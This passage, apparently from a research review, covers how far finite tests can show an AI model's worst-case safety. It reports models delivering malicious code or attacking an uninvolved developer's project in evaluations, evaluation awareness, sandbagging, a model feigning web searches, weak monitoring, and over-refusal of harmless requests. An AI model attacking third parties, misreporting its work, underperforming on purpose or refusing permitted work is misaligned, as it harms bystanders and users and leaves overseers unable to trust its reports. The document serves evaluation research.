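GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but apparently for different reasons. When GPT-5.5 did not attack, its written reasoning was mostly about the difficulty of carrying out the attack, so its score may partly reflect limited ability. A more capable model with the same inclinations could score much worse. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. Written reasoning isn't a fully reliable guide to why a model acted, but recording it reveals a difference between the two models that their scores don't show.

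The average over the 100 scenarios also missed a context in which two models behaved badly. GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never delivered malicious code in the new scenarios, but both frequently continued the attack when the researchers placed them at the critical point in the original incident, where they inherited a summary of work in which the attack was already under way. An evaluator with only the 100 scenarios would have concluded that neither model was likely to continue the attack.

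Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5 in the 100 scenarios, and XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have helped. AISI can't rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognised the test. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment evaluation in only 2% of runs, while the newer models did so much more often. Both explanations fit the data, and more runs of the same scenarios won't show which is right.

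GPT-6 Astra's 32%, by contrast, may overstate what it would do on the real internet, because in 89% of runs it correctly stated that its tools were returning made-up results. Its attacks still broke the rules of its task.

### Pervasive and context-dependent misalignment

Anthropic had to deal with these weaknesses in the evidence when it assessed its models' dangers in its *Risk Report* (2026), published twenty days after AISI's incident began. The report covers the period up to 15 July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

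The report separates *pervasive* misalignment, which would affect a model in most of what it does, from *context-dependent* misalignment, which would appear only in particular circumstances. It says that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to exist undetected. For severe context-dependent misalignment, it says only that the expected harm is low, and it argues that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

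This difference makes sense because tests find widespread problems more reliably than rare ones. An audit of varied situations should find a problem that occurs in most contexts, unless the model hides it. If the problem occurs in one context in 100,000, a hundred random audits will almost certainly miss it, and a deliberate search will find it only if someone thinks of the right scenario. Anthropic therefore needs to show that the damage from any bad context would be limited, but doesn't need to prove that there are none.

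Anthropic cites four lines of evidence against pervasive misalignment: experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, the way the current models were trained, and the results of alignment tests. It judges that each line alone makes pervasive misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely". Combining evidence this way works well if the lines of evidence would fail for different reasons. Evaluation awareness could weaken more than one of them, because confidence in earlier models also came partly from how they behaved in tests. The report's stated limitations include the possibility that the models are more aware of being tested than Anthropic believes, and that some forms of context-dependent misalignment are harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

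AISI's incident began ten days after the period the report covers and involved Mythos 5, one of the report's two main models. The behaviour looks context-dependent, since Mythos 5 could say the attack was wrong when asked, but carry it out when deep in a difficult task. The incident caused no real harm, so it doesn't contradict the claim about expected harm, but it does cast some doubt on the safeguards. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in one of Anthropic's own incidents, the company's automatic review of transcripts would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

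In October, three METR researchers reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it assesses the company's argument and adds no new tests of the models. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

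Jurkovic and colleagues base their conclusion about what the models will do largely on what the models can't do. This requires ruling out abilities, which is difficult because a search can miss an ability that a model has, for instance if the model is sandbagging. Inability also gives less protection as models become more capable. In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code more often than the less capable Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's two newer models did so more often than GPT-5.5. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that growing ability may be part of the reason. In July, an outside developer read Mythos 5's code and saw that it was malicious, but a more capable model might have hidden this better.

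## How much can a finite number of tests show about the worst case?

Suppose a developer runs 520 test prompts on a model and sees no failures. If the developer drew each prompt independently and at random from some range of use, and the model fails at rate $p$ over that range, the probability of a clean run is $(1-p)^{520}$. A high failure rate would make this result very unlikely. By the usual convention, the developer rejects any rate at which a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. For $n$ tests, the highest rate that remains is the solution of

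$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

In statistics, the *rule of three* gives an upper bound on the failure rate when no test fails. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set it out for medical researchers in 1983. For zero failures in 520 tests, the bound is 0.57%. A model with that failure rate would fail about 5,700 times in a million uses. One failure in those 520 tests would raise the bound to about 0.9%.

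OpenAI has tried random sampling on a large scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. They measured the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies and compared them with the rates after release. For GPT-5.4, they also predicted that no new kind of misalignment would appear at a rate of about 0.003% or more, the bound the rule of three gives for 100,000 clean conversations. An audit of conversations after the release found none.

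Most of the forecast rates were within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product. The rule of three doesn't account for such differences, because it covers only random sampling error. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. The chance of seeing it even once is about 10%.

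The same rule helps to interpret a jailbreak search that finds nothing. Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations of known tricks on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and none was a universal jailbreak. If the draws were independent and the grader made no mistakes, universal jailbreaks make up less than 0.3% of the possible combinations, and an attacker who drew from them at random would need more than 330 tries on average to find one. But the grader did make mistakes, and the result doesn't show how well an attacker would do with a trick that wasn't included. The rule doesn't apply to the 500 further attacks that an expert chose, because they weren't a random sample.

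### Why this bounds an average and not a worst case

If a model always fails in one of 10,000 equally common allowed contexts and never in the others, a tester who tries 520 different contexts at random has a 5.2% chance of including the bad one. Otherwise, the tester sees no failures and reports a failure rate below 0.57%. This report is correct, since the average failure rate is 0.01%. But the worst-case score is zero, and an attacker who knows the bad context succeeds every time.

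Running the same 520 contexts again wouldn't help. To have a 95% chance of finding the bad context, the tester would have to try 9,500 of the 10,000.

Even the bound on the average holds only for the range of use the tester sampled. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two public sets of harmful prompts, with 9,089 real user queries. On one measure of text similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against each other and 0.057 against the real queries. A test with no failures on prompts like these is weak evidence about ordinary use unless there is some further reason to connect the two. The benchmark prompts might still resemble real attacks, as their designers intended, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

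### How strong is the evidence from a clean run?

A clean run is good evidence of safety only if a less safe model would probably have failed. To measure this, Kaur compares two hypotheses: the model fails at a worrying rate $p$, or it fails at half that rate, which is acceptable. The likelihood ratio of a clean run is

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^{n}.$$

Multiplying the prior odds of the riskier hypothesis by $\Lambda$ gives the odds after the test. $\Lambda$ works like the factor $1-d$ for a failed elicitation search, except that here even the acceptable model sometimes fails. With 520 prompts and a worrying rate of 1%, $\Lambda$ is about 0.07, so a 50% chance that the model is the riskier one falls to 7%. With a worrying rate of 0.1%, $\Lambda$ is 0.77 and the chance falls only from 50% to 44%.

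The table gives the number of independent prompts that a clean run needs for each worrying rate.

| Aim | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the riskier hypothesis | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Give the riskier model less than a 5% chance of a clean run | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
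| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

How far the odds need to fall depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a regulator starts at even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay, they need the odds in the bottom row of the table.

Kaur assumes that at most 100,000 independent prompts are feasible. With that many, a run with no failures can halve the odds only if the worrying rate is at least about 1.4 in 100,000. For rarer harms, Kaur advises developers to stop building larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. The limit seems low for a company with its own traffic, since Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases. But using ten times as many prompts lowers the detectable rate only tenfold, which is still not enough for a harm that would be intolerable even once in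 a billion uses.

Kaur also compares a clean run with a run that contains one failure. With 520 prompts and a worrying rate of 1%, the clean run carries 1.4 times as much evidence as the run with one failure, which Kaur presents as a point in favour of benchmarks. Both results favour the safer hypothesis at that rate, so the comparison is easy to misread. A model that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times in 520 prompts, and one that fails 0.5% of the time should fail two or three times, so a single failure fits the safer model better. At a worrying rate of 0.1%, the two results favour different hypotheses. A clean run multiplies the odds of the riskier hypothesis by 0.77, and a single failure multiplies them by 1.54. These comparisons concern failure rates. The claim that the model never fails is refuted by one reproducible failure.

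These calculations treat every prompt as independent, but the writers of a benchmark often produce many versions of one template. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the rest, so the extra versions add little information. If each family has $m$ prompts on average and results within a family have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective sample size is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

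With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1 within each family, 520 prompts give about as much information as 153 independent ones, so the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 2% instead of 0.57%. Kaur treats this as a rough correction and recommends that published bounds use a model that accounts directly for the dependence between prompts.

### A test has to separate safe models from unsafe ones

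A skilled red team can provide much stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Because its members base each attempt on the last, a hundred attempts in one campaign count as one trial, not a hundred. Let $q_1$ be the probability that a campaign breaks an unsafe model and $q_0$ the probability that it breaks a safe one. A campaign that fails multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

$$\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}.$$

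If a red team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed campaign cuts the odds that a model is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. A fixed benchmark would need a clean run of about 4,400 prompts to do the same at a worrying rate of 0.1%. If the team instead breaks 85% of safe models, a failed campaign cuts the odds only to two-thirds, and if it breaks 90% of both kinds, a failed campaign doesn't change the odds at all. This could happen if the team counts trivial answers as successes, because even safe models will usually give some. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't show that a test is informative.

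These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, and real values are hard to obtain. To estimate $q_1$, testers need a model they know is unsafe, such as the password-locked models in the sandbagging experiments. The estimate will be too high if the model under test hides its behaviour better than the reference model. Testers also need $q_0$, which is easy to neglect. In the first round of Taylor and colleagues' auditing game, the evaluators suspected all three honest models and cleared only a model that was sandbagging, so their approval was not evidence of honesty.

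### Eight public test suites

Kaur applied this analysis to eight widely used test suites. The harm rates are assumed and are the same for every suite, so the calculation uses only the number of prompts in each. The table covers five of the eight. Its last two columns are calculated from the formula for a clean run, assuming the prompts are independent.

| Suite | Contents | Prompts | 95% upper bound after a clean run | Chance that a model failing 0.1% of the time has a clean run |
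|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | Harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse | 250 | 1.2% | 78% |
| StrongREJECT | Harmful requests | 313 | 0.95% | 73% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 400 | 0.75% | 67% |
| AdvBench | Harmful requests | 520 | 0.57% | 59% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | Multiple-choice questions about safety | 2,100 | 0.14% | 12% |

If a 1% failure rate counts as unsafe, seven of the eight suites have enough tests that an unsafe model would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. None has enough tests if a 0.1% failure rate counts as unsafe.

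Comparing two models' failure rates takes many more prompts than setting an upper limit on one model's rate. Suppose a new model fails 0.5% of the time and its predecessor 1%. Kaur calculates that XSTest would detect the improvement 15% of the time, AdvBench 23% and SafetyBench 59%. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,700 prompts per model. When the older model's failure rate is 8%, half of the suites are large enough to reach 80%. A company that tests a few hundred prompts and announces that it has halved a rare kind of failure therefore has weak evidence, even if the claim is true.

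This comparison ranks the suites by size, not quality. Neither the smallest nor the largest suite in the table is used to elicit harmful output. XSTest, as Kaur uses it, measures excessive refusal, and SafetyBench tests what a model knows about safety. Although the exact percentages depend on the harm rates assumed, at any plausible rates public suites can detect common failures but not very rare ones.

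### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

A tester who records only whether each prompt passed or failed misses how likely each prompt is to get a harmful reply. A prompt that gets one once in a thousand tries and a prompt that gets one once in a billion will both usually pass, but the first suggests that a worse prompt may be close by. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these differences to predict how dangerous the worst prompt in a much larger set will be.

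They first estimate each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that only one prompt in $n$ reaches. They assume that for large $n$,

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k},$$

with constants $C$ and $k$ that they fit to the ten riskiest prompts in the test set. This assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, such as the highest flood in a century. As an invented example, suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of about 1 in 9 million ($e^{-16}$) and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of about 1 in 160,000 ($e^{-12}$). Each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the exponent by 0.75, so the forecast is about 1 in 8,100 for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and 1 in 850 for the riskiest of 100,000. The tester may have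 seen no harmful replies at all in the original 1,000.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 100,000 generated requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, 72% of forecasts of the worst prompt were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. If that average covers the same forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by an average factor of at least 3,000 or so. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on a bell curve.

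Most of these tests measured the probability that a model would produce one fixed sentence of instructions, because that takes little compute. The true chance of a harmful reply is higher, since a model can give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment with sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts for the worst prompt were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. The forecasts went up to sets a thousand times the size of the test set, so we don't know how well the method works for billions of uses.

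The forecasts also depend on future prompts coming from the same source as the test prompts. A forum post, *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, suggests that the pattern may reflect how risk varies among the prompts in a dataset more than how a model's replies vary in a given situation. If so, a forecast from one collection of prompts may not carry over to another. Jones and colleagues also assume that attackers don't adapt, so someone who studies the model could find a prompt that is riskier than the forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 random prompts.

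*SCARCE* (2026) aims to estimate the chance of a safety violation per conversation turn when a given fraction of users is adversarial. This makes that fraction, an important assumption, explicit, but someone has to supply it, and the result is still an average over users.

### Estimating the risk of a single prompt

Forecasts like these need accurate elicitation probabilities, but plain sampling gives poor estimates of small ones. If a model gives a harmful reply once in a million tries, a tester who samples 1,000 replies will almost always see none and estimate zero. If one does appear, the estimate will be at least a thousand times too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns of severe errors in both directions.

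Angell and colleagues get around this with *importance sampling*. They make an unsafe version of the model by *steering* it, which means adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity that makes harmful replies more likely. They sample replies from this unsafe version and correct for the change. If $x_1, \dots, x_k$ are the sampled replies and $h(x)$ is 1 when a judge rates a reply harmful and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

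$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

If the unsafe version gives some harmful reply 2,000 times as often as the original, each appearance of that reply counts as 1/2,000 of a failure. The estimate is correct on average as long as the unsafe version can produce every harmful reply that the original can. It will usually be too low if the original can be harmful in a way that the unsafe version rarely is.

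In tests on small open models, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling to get similar results, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 plain samples per request but left out requests where those samples included no harmful reply, so the smallest estimates are unconfirmed.

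They also had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model being tested. Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful reply was about 1 in 8 million for one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but 28% for one rewording of it. A precise estimate for one prompt can therefore be almost useless for predicting the result of another, even one with the same meaning.

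Angell and colleagues predicted the worst case among new prompts by using 30% of the reworded requests to estimate $F(\tau)$, the share of prompts whose risk is at most $\tau$. The chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds $\tau$ is then $1 - F(\tau)^n$. The predictions agreed well with the other 70%. This was a fairly easy test because they split the reworded requests at random, so most of the "unseen" prompts would have been rewordings of requests already in the first group. The method also requires the model's weights and a reliable judge, and so far they have tried it only on single replies from models that don't reason before answering.

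Newer methods relax some of these requirements. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model and shifts effort towards unfinished replies that look likely to become harmful. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes one that needs only a model's replies, so the researchers could use it on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It divides a rare event into stages, each more severe than the last. If there are four stages and one in ten of the prompts that reach each stage passes it, the event has a probability of 1 in 10,000, which the tester can estimate without waiting for a one-in-10,000 draw. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate the probability of extremely long, wasteful replies. But the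 researchers drew the prompts from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and they say the results don't estimate how often such replies occur in real use.

The best method for estimating the probability of a rare event depends partly on whether an overestimate or an underestimate is worse. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared several methods on small models for which they knew the true probabilities, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Some methods often returned zero because they never found an input that triggered the event. Another tended to overestimate, and it did better than the others when the scoring penalised underestimates heavily but generally worse when the scoring treated both errors alike. Parulekar and Liu suggest that a method that tends to overestimate may be preferable for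 catastrophic risks.

### Certain lower bounds and loose upper ones

A statistical estimate can be wrong by bad luck, but Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, calculate a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of harm. The bound applies to one fixed prompt and a given test of what counts as harmful. A model's possible replies form a tree that branches at each word, and the model assigns a probability to every branch. The researchers search for harmful branches and add up their probabilities. Any harmful branches they miss would only increase the total, so the true probability is at least as high as their figure. They use the model's internal activity to decide where to search, and if this guide is poor, the bound is lower but still valid.

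In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, and a reply counted as harmful if it named any of three chemicals. After the model had generated only 1,000 tokens, plain sampling had found no harmful reply. At one setting, the tree search showed that the probability of a harmful reply was at least 6 in 10 million, while sampling gave an upper limit of 4.9% with 95% confidence. The true probability could therefore be anywhere between these limits, which differ by a factor of about 80,000.

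This method can prove that a model can give a harmful reply, but it can't certify that the chance of one is very small. More samples would lower the upper limit on that chance slowly, at the usual rate of about $1/n$. The tree could give an equally certain upper limit only if the search found harmless branches that account for nearly all of the probability, which is much harder than finding a few harmful ones. The result also covers only one prompt, and Angell and colleagues' rewordings show that it may reveal little about others.

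### When can finite tests certify a whole family of tasks?

Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, prove when tests on some tasks can support a claim about all of them. They first consider a model that will work in $m$ environments, each with its own mix of tasks, and ask how many tests it takes to estimate the failure rate in every environment to within $\varepsilon$. If the environments have nothing in common, the number grows in proportion to $m/\varepsilon^2$, about what testing each one separately would take, and finding only the worst environment is no easier.

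If the environments overlap, far fewer tests may be enough. Suppose the online shop's refund agent serves 1,000 towns, and each town sends a different mix of the same five kinds of request. The shop can test all five kinds equally and then weight the results by each town's mix. This is importance sampling again, and one set of tests serves every town. Wu and colleagues measure the overlap by

$$V = \min_q \max_i \sum_z \frac{(p_i(z)-q(z))^2}{q(z)},$$

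where $p_i(z)$ is the share of task $z$ in environment $i$ and $q$ is the mix of tasks that the evaluator uses. $V$ is small when one test mix can cover whatever is common in any of the environments. The number of tests needed is at most of order

$$\frac{(1+V)\,\log(m/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of error. In the example, $V$ is at most 4, however many towns there are, and the number of towns enters only through the logarithm. This supports a limited kind of worst-case claim, since the shop can say how the agent performs on average in its worst town.

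An attacker amounts to an environment with only one context. If the family includes such an environment for each of the 10,000 contexts in the earlier example, $V$ is 9,999, so the evaluator has to test essentially every context.

The second result concerns rules that a model should follow on every input, such as adding correctly or never revealing a password. Wu and colleagues consider a model that takes a string of $b$ binary digits and either succeeds or fails. An evaluator can choose up to $T$ inputs, and may choose each one in light of earlier answers, in order to estimate the total number of failing inputs to within $M$. They prove that no method can do this with a success rate of at least two-thirds for every model in a broad class, if

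$$T\,(2M+1) \le 2^{\,b-2}.$$

The proof uses a coin toss to choose between a perfect model and one that fails on a block of $2M+1$ consecutive inputs in a random place. Under the condition above, the evaluator's tests miss the block at least three-quarters of the time. Both models then give the same answers, and no estimate can be within $M$ of both 0 and $2M+1$. The evaluator is therefore wrong at least $\tfrac34 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac38$ of the time, which is more than a third. Choosing inputs adaptively doesn't help, because correct answers don't reveal where the block is.

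With 40-digit inputs and $M = 1{,}000$, this rules out success with up to about 137 million tests. The flawed model is simple, since it only has to check whether the input lies between two numbers. Its average failure rate is about 2 in a billion, so an evaluator who reported a very low average would be right, but the tests can't show that the model never fails.

Wu and colleagues prove the theorem for small logical circuits and expect, but don't prove, something similar for neural networks. It doesn't show that real language models have such isolated faults. The theorem also assumes that the evaluator can only send inputs and read outputs. An attacker with the same access and no more tries would be unlikely to find the block either. Someone who planted the fault during training, or who can study the weights, is a greater danger because they don't need to search blindly.

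An evaluator can certify a model's worst-case behavior when its behavior on tested inputs sufficiently constrains its behavior on untested ones. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which report whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If an evaluator knows that a model computes some parity function, ten random tests will expose a wrong one 99.9% of the time, and a few more make detection almost certain. Wu and colleagues leave open which properties of more realistic models would allow a similar guarantee.

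## How often do published evaluations support a different claim from the one they make?

No published study appears to have measured how often this happens. A direct count would take a sample of published evaluations, record whether each claim is about some, most or all contexts and what kind of test was run, and report how often the claim and test don't match. Researchers have counted related faults, and a few individual cases are well documented. This evidence shows that certain mistakes happen, and roughly how common some of them are in particular bodies of work, but it doesn't give an overall rate.

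A count would also have to separate missing information from wrong inference, which can look alike to a reader. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the full records of the test could justify the claim. If they could, the report only left something out; otherwise, the inference was wrong. A developer that reports that a model failed hacking exercises without giving the token budget has left out information, because the budget may have been generous. A developer that concludes from 500 refusals that no attacker can succeed has made a wrong inference, which a fuller description of the 500 prompts wouldn't fix.

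### Five mismatches

The best-documented mismatch is citing weak elicitation as evidence that a model cannot do something. In 2024, Meta's researchers played down the threat from language models based on CyberSecEval 2, a test in which they had not allowed the models to reason. Scoring can understate a model's ability as much as prompting can. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, with one attempt per task. When it later rescored the test to allow several attempts, the result was about 0.72. People who want research done can usually try more than once and keep the best result, so the higher figure better reflects what the model could do for them.

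Another mismatch is citing refusal rates on fixed prompts as evidence that a model is robust. In the nearest documented example, Wallace and colleagues criticised developers of open-weight models for often reporting refusal rates even though attackers can train the refusals away. Anthropic avoids the problem with Claude Sonnet 5 by claiming only that it refuses more reliably than the previous model on a named set of coding-agent test cases, and admits in the same sentence that it also refuses more harmless requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 makes a stronger claim, describing breaking the model's cyber safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". This claim is about how much effort an attacker needs, so supporting it requires a search by capable attackers, and a refusal rate on a fixed list would not be enough.

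Someone might also cite best-of-$k$ success as evidence of reliability, for example by recommending an agent for work that allows only one try because it solved 70% of tasks within ten. There seems to be no clear published case of this mistake. The closest is in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, where a table compares the model's one-try results on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with other models' best-of-32 results. A note under the table explains the difference, which if anything favours the other models.

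There are also no clear examples of provoked misconduct being cited as a usual tendency. Summerfield and colleagues accused researchers of something close to it when they compared studies of AI scheming with the ape-language experiments. But the evaluators who publish these scenarios mostly warn against reading the rates as forecasts, and the mistake is probably more common when other people retell the results. A documented case shows the opposite risk. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it said that the model's level of misaligned behaviour was low according to its automated alignment assessment, and it correctly limited the claim to that assessment. Less than seven weeks later, Mythos 5 attacked an uninvolved developer's project during the UK AISI's tests. A reader who had taken the good average as a promise about long, unsupervised hacking jobs would have been badly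 misled.

The last mismatch is concluding that a model lacks a capability after testing it with its safeguards on. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) describes a case involving Claude Fable 5. When the model returned in July after the US government's export restrictions, many users insisted that it had become less capable. An outside benchmarking company found within a day that the weights were the same. A filter had been sending the hardest tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8, without any notice. The product did perform worse, as users had observed, but they were wrong to conclude that the model had become less capable.

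Some errors fit none of these five types. FAR.AI's announcement of its jailbreak leaderboard changed "at least one area" to "every domain", which made a model look more dangerous than the data show. Such errors therefore do not always favour the developer.

### What audits of academic papers have counted

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), the largest relevant audit, searched OpenAlex, a database of scholarly publications, for papers on language models dated between January 2022 and the start of April 2026. Gringras and Salahshoor screened 112,303 records and kept the 18,574 that tested a named language model on an applied task, such as a medical or legal one, and gave a numerical result. A language model then read each title and abstract and recorded whether the conclusion was about the tested model or about AI in general. Gringras and Salahshoor coded 231 of the papers themselves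 and used their coding to correct the language model's errors.

Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about AI as a class, with a 95% interval of 47.3% to 57.9%. The odds that an abstract does so rise by about 23% with each year of publication. As an example, they imagine a study that gives a small, cheap model a plain prompt with no reasoning, tools or web search, and reports that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis". A newspaper could then shorten this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and a doctor who read either version could not tell what the researchers had tested.

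A general conclusion is not always a mistake, though. Let $p_m(c)$ be the probability that model $m$ succeeds in context $c$, and let $t$ be the pass mark. "AI can do X" and "AI cannot do X" are then

$$\exists m\,\exists c:\ p_m(c) > t \qquad\qquad \forall m\,\forall c:\ p_m(c) \le t.$$

A study of one model in one context can prove the claim on the left, because one success is enough, but not the claim on the right, which covers every model and every way of using it. The 52.5% is not an error rate, because it includes both kinds of claim, along with claims that AI usually does something, which need evidence about typical models and typical use. Gringras and Salahshoor say they can't tell which abstracts are wrong, since that would take new tests with better models and settings.

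Their figures on missing information are easier to interpret. They could retrieve the full text of 4,766 papers, about a quarter of the total. Of the 524 that tested a model with an optional reasoning mode, 111 (21.2%) stated whether it was on. Among abstracts, the share was 2.2%. Only 5.6% of the full texts on models that can use tools stated whether the researchers had provided any. Just 36 of 3,052 papers (1.2%) reported every setting that applied to their model. Among papers from 2026, the share was 3%.

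Publication in a leading journal doesn't guarantee these details. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit by Ko and colleagues (2025) of 159 medical papers in journals from the top tenth of their field. Of these papers, 96.9% named the model version, but only 49.1% gave the exact prompt, 15.1% dealt with the randomness of the model's answers and 6.3% said whether the model had web access. Without information about randomness, readers can't tell whether a score reflects one lucky run or steady performance, so they can't check most of these papers for a best-of-$k$ mismatch.

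Small omissions can add up to a large underestimate. If a study falls short of good practice in nine ways, and each lowers the measured performance by 5%, the study measures $0.95^9$, or 63%, of what the model can do. If each lowers it by 10%, the study measures 39%. Gringras and Salahshoor also describe a case in which a strong model with generous settings scores 80.8% on a well-known software benchmark, and nine downgrades reduce the score to 9.9%. This case is only an illustration, because six of the nine steps are estimates and the other three change the model as well as the setting. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, although good tools may make up for a poor prompt.

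Papers also tend to test models that are behind the best available. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and scores GPT-5 at 150, the median paper's model was 10.45 points below the best model at the time of testing. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. But most papers don't give the date of testing, and Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed it was 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a year lowers it to 3.83. Among the 746 papers in this analysis that gave a date, the median gap was 3.52 points, though those papers may be more careful in other ways, so their gap might not be typical. The literature does seem to lag, but the size of the lag is uncertain.

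Vague reporting can make the lag look larger. In 810 of the 8,775 papers from 2025, the strongest model recorded was GPT-3.5, released in 2022, or something older. Only 174 of those papers named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the others wrote only "ChatGPT", which Gringras and Salahshoor counted as GPT-3.5 under a rule fixed beforehand. When they instead guessed the version from the publication date, the overall median gap fell from 10.45 to 9.01.

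Gringras and Salahshoor found no evidence that papers with negative conclusions test models that are further behind, as would be expected if weak elicitation were the main source of "AI cannot" papers. The gap was 0.29 points smaller in negative papers than in positive ones, with an interval that includes zero. This counts against the suspicion that sceptical researchers pick weak models. The result is less informative about other parts of elicitation, such as prompts and tools, because so few papers describe them.

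A stricter measure counts papers that meet three conditions: they test a model at least 12 points behind the best available; they use weak elicitation or omit a key setting, such as whether reasoning was on; and they draw a conclusion about AI in general without comparing the model with a person. In fields where a human comparison would be expected, 8.9% of papers met all three. If either a general conclusion or a missing human comparison is enough to meet the third condition, the share rises to 36.8%. These figures are probably the closest available estimates of how often papers cite weakly elicited results as evidence that AI cannot do something. The match is loose because the figures include papers with positive conclusions and papers that omitted settings but may have chosen good ones.

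An earlier audit by Ren and colleagues (2024), at the Center for AI Safety, found a different problem, in which the test doesn't measure safety at all. They compared claims about safety with the evidence behind them across a set of benchmarks and found that many safety benchmarks track general capability, so a model that does better on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning tends to score better on these too. A developer could therefore report progress on safety just by making its model more capable, which Ren and colleagues called "safetywashing". The models they studied are now old, but their proposed check of comparing safety scores with capability scores would still detect this.

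### What company reports left out

Academic papers mostly test finished products from outside. Claims that a dangerous capability is absent come mainly from developers, and no audit of comparable size covers their reports.

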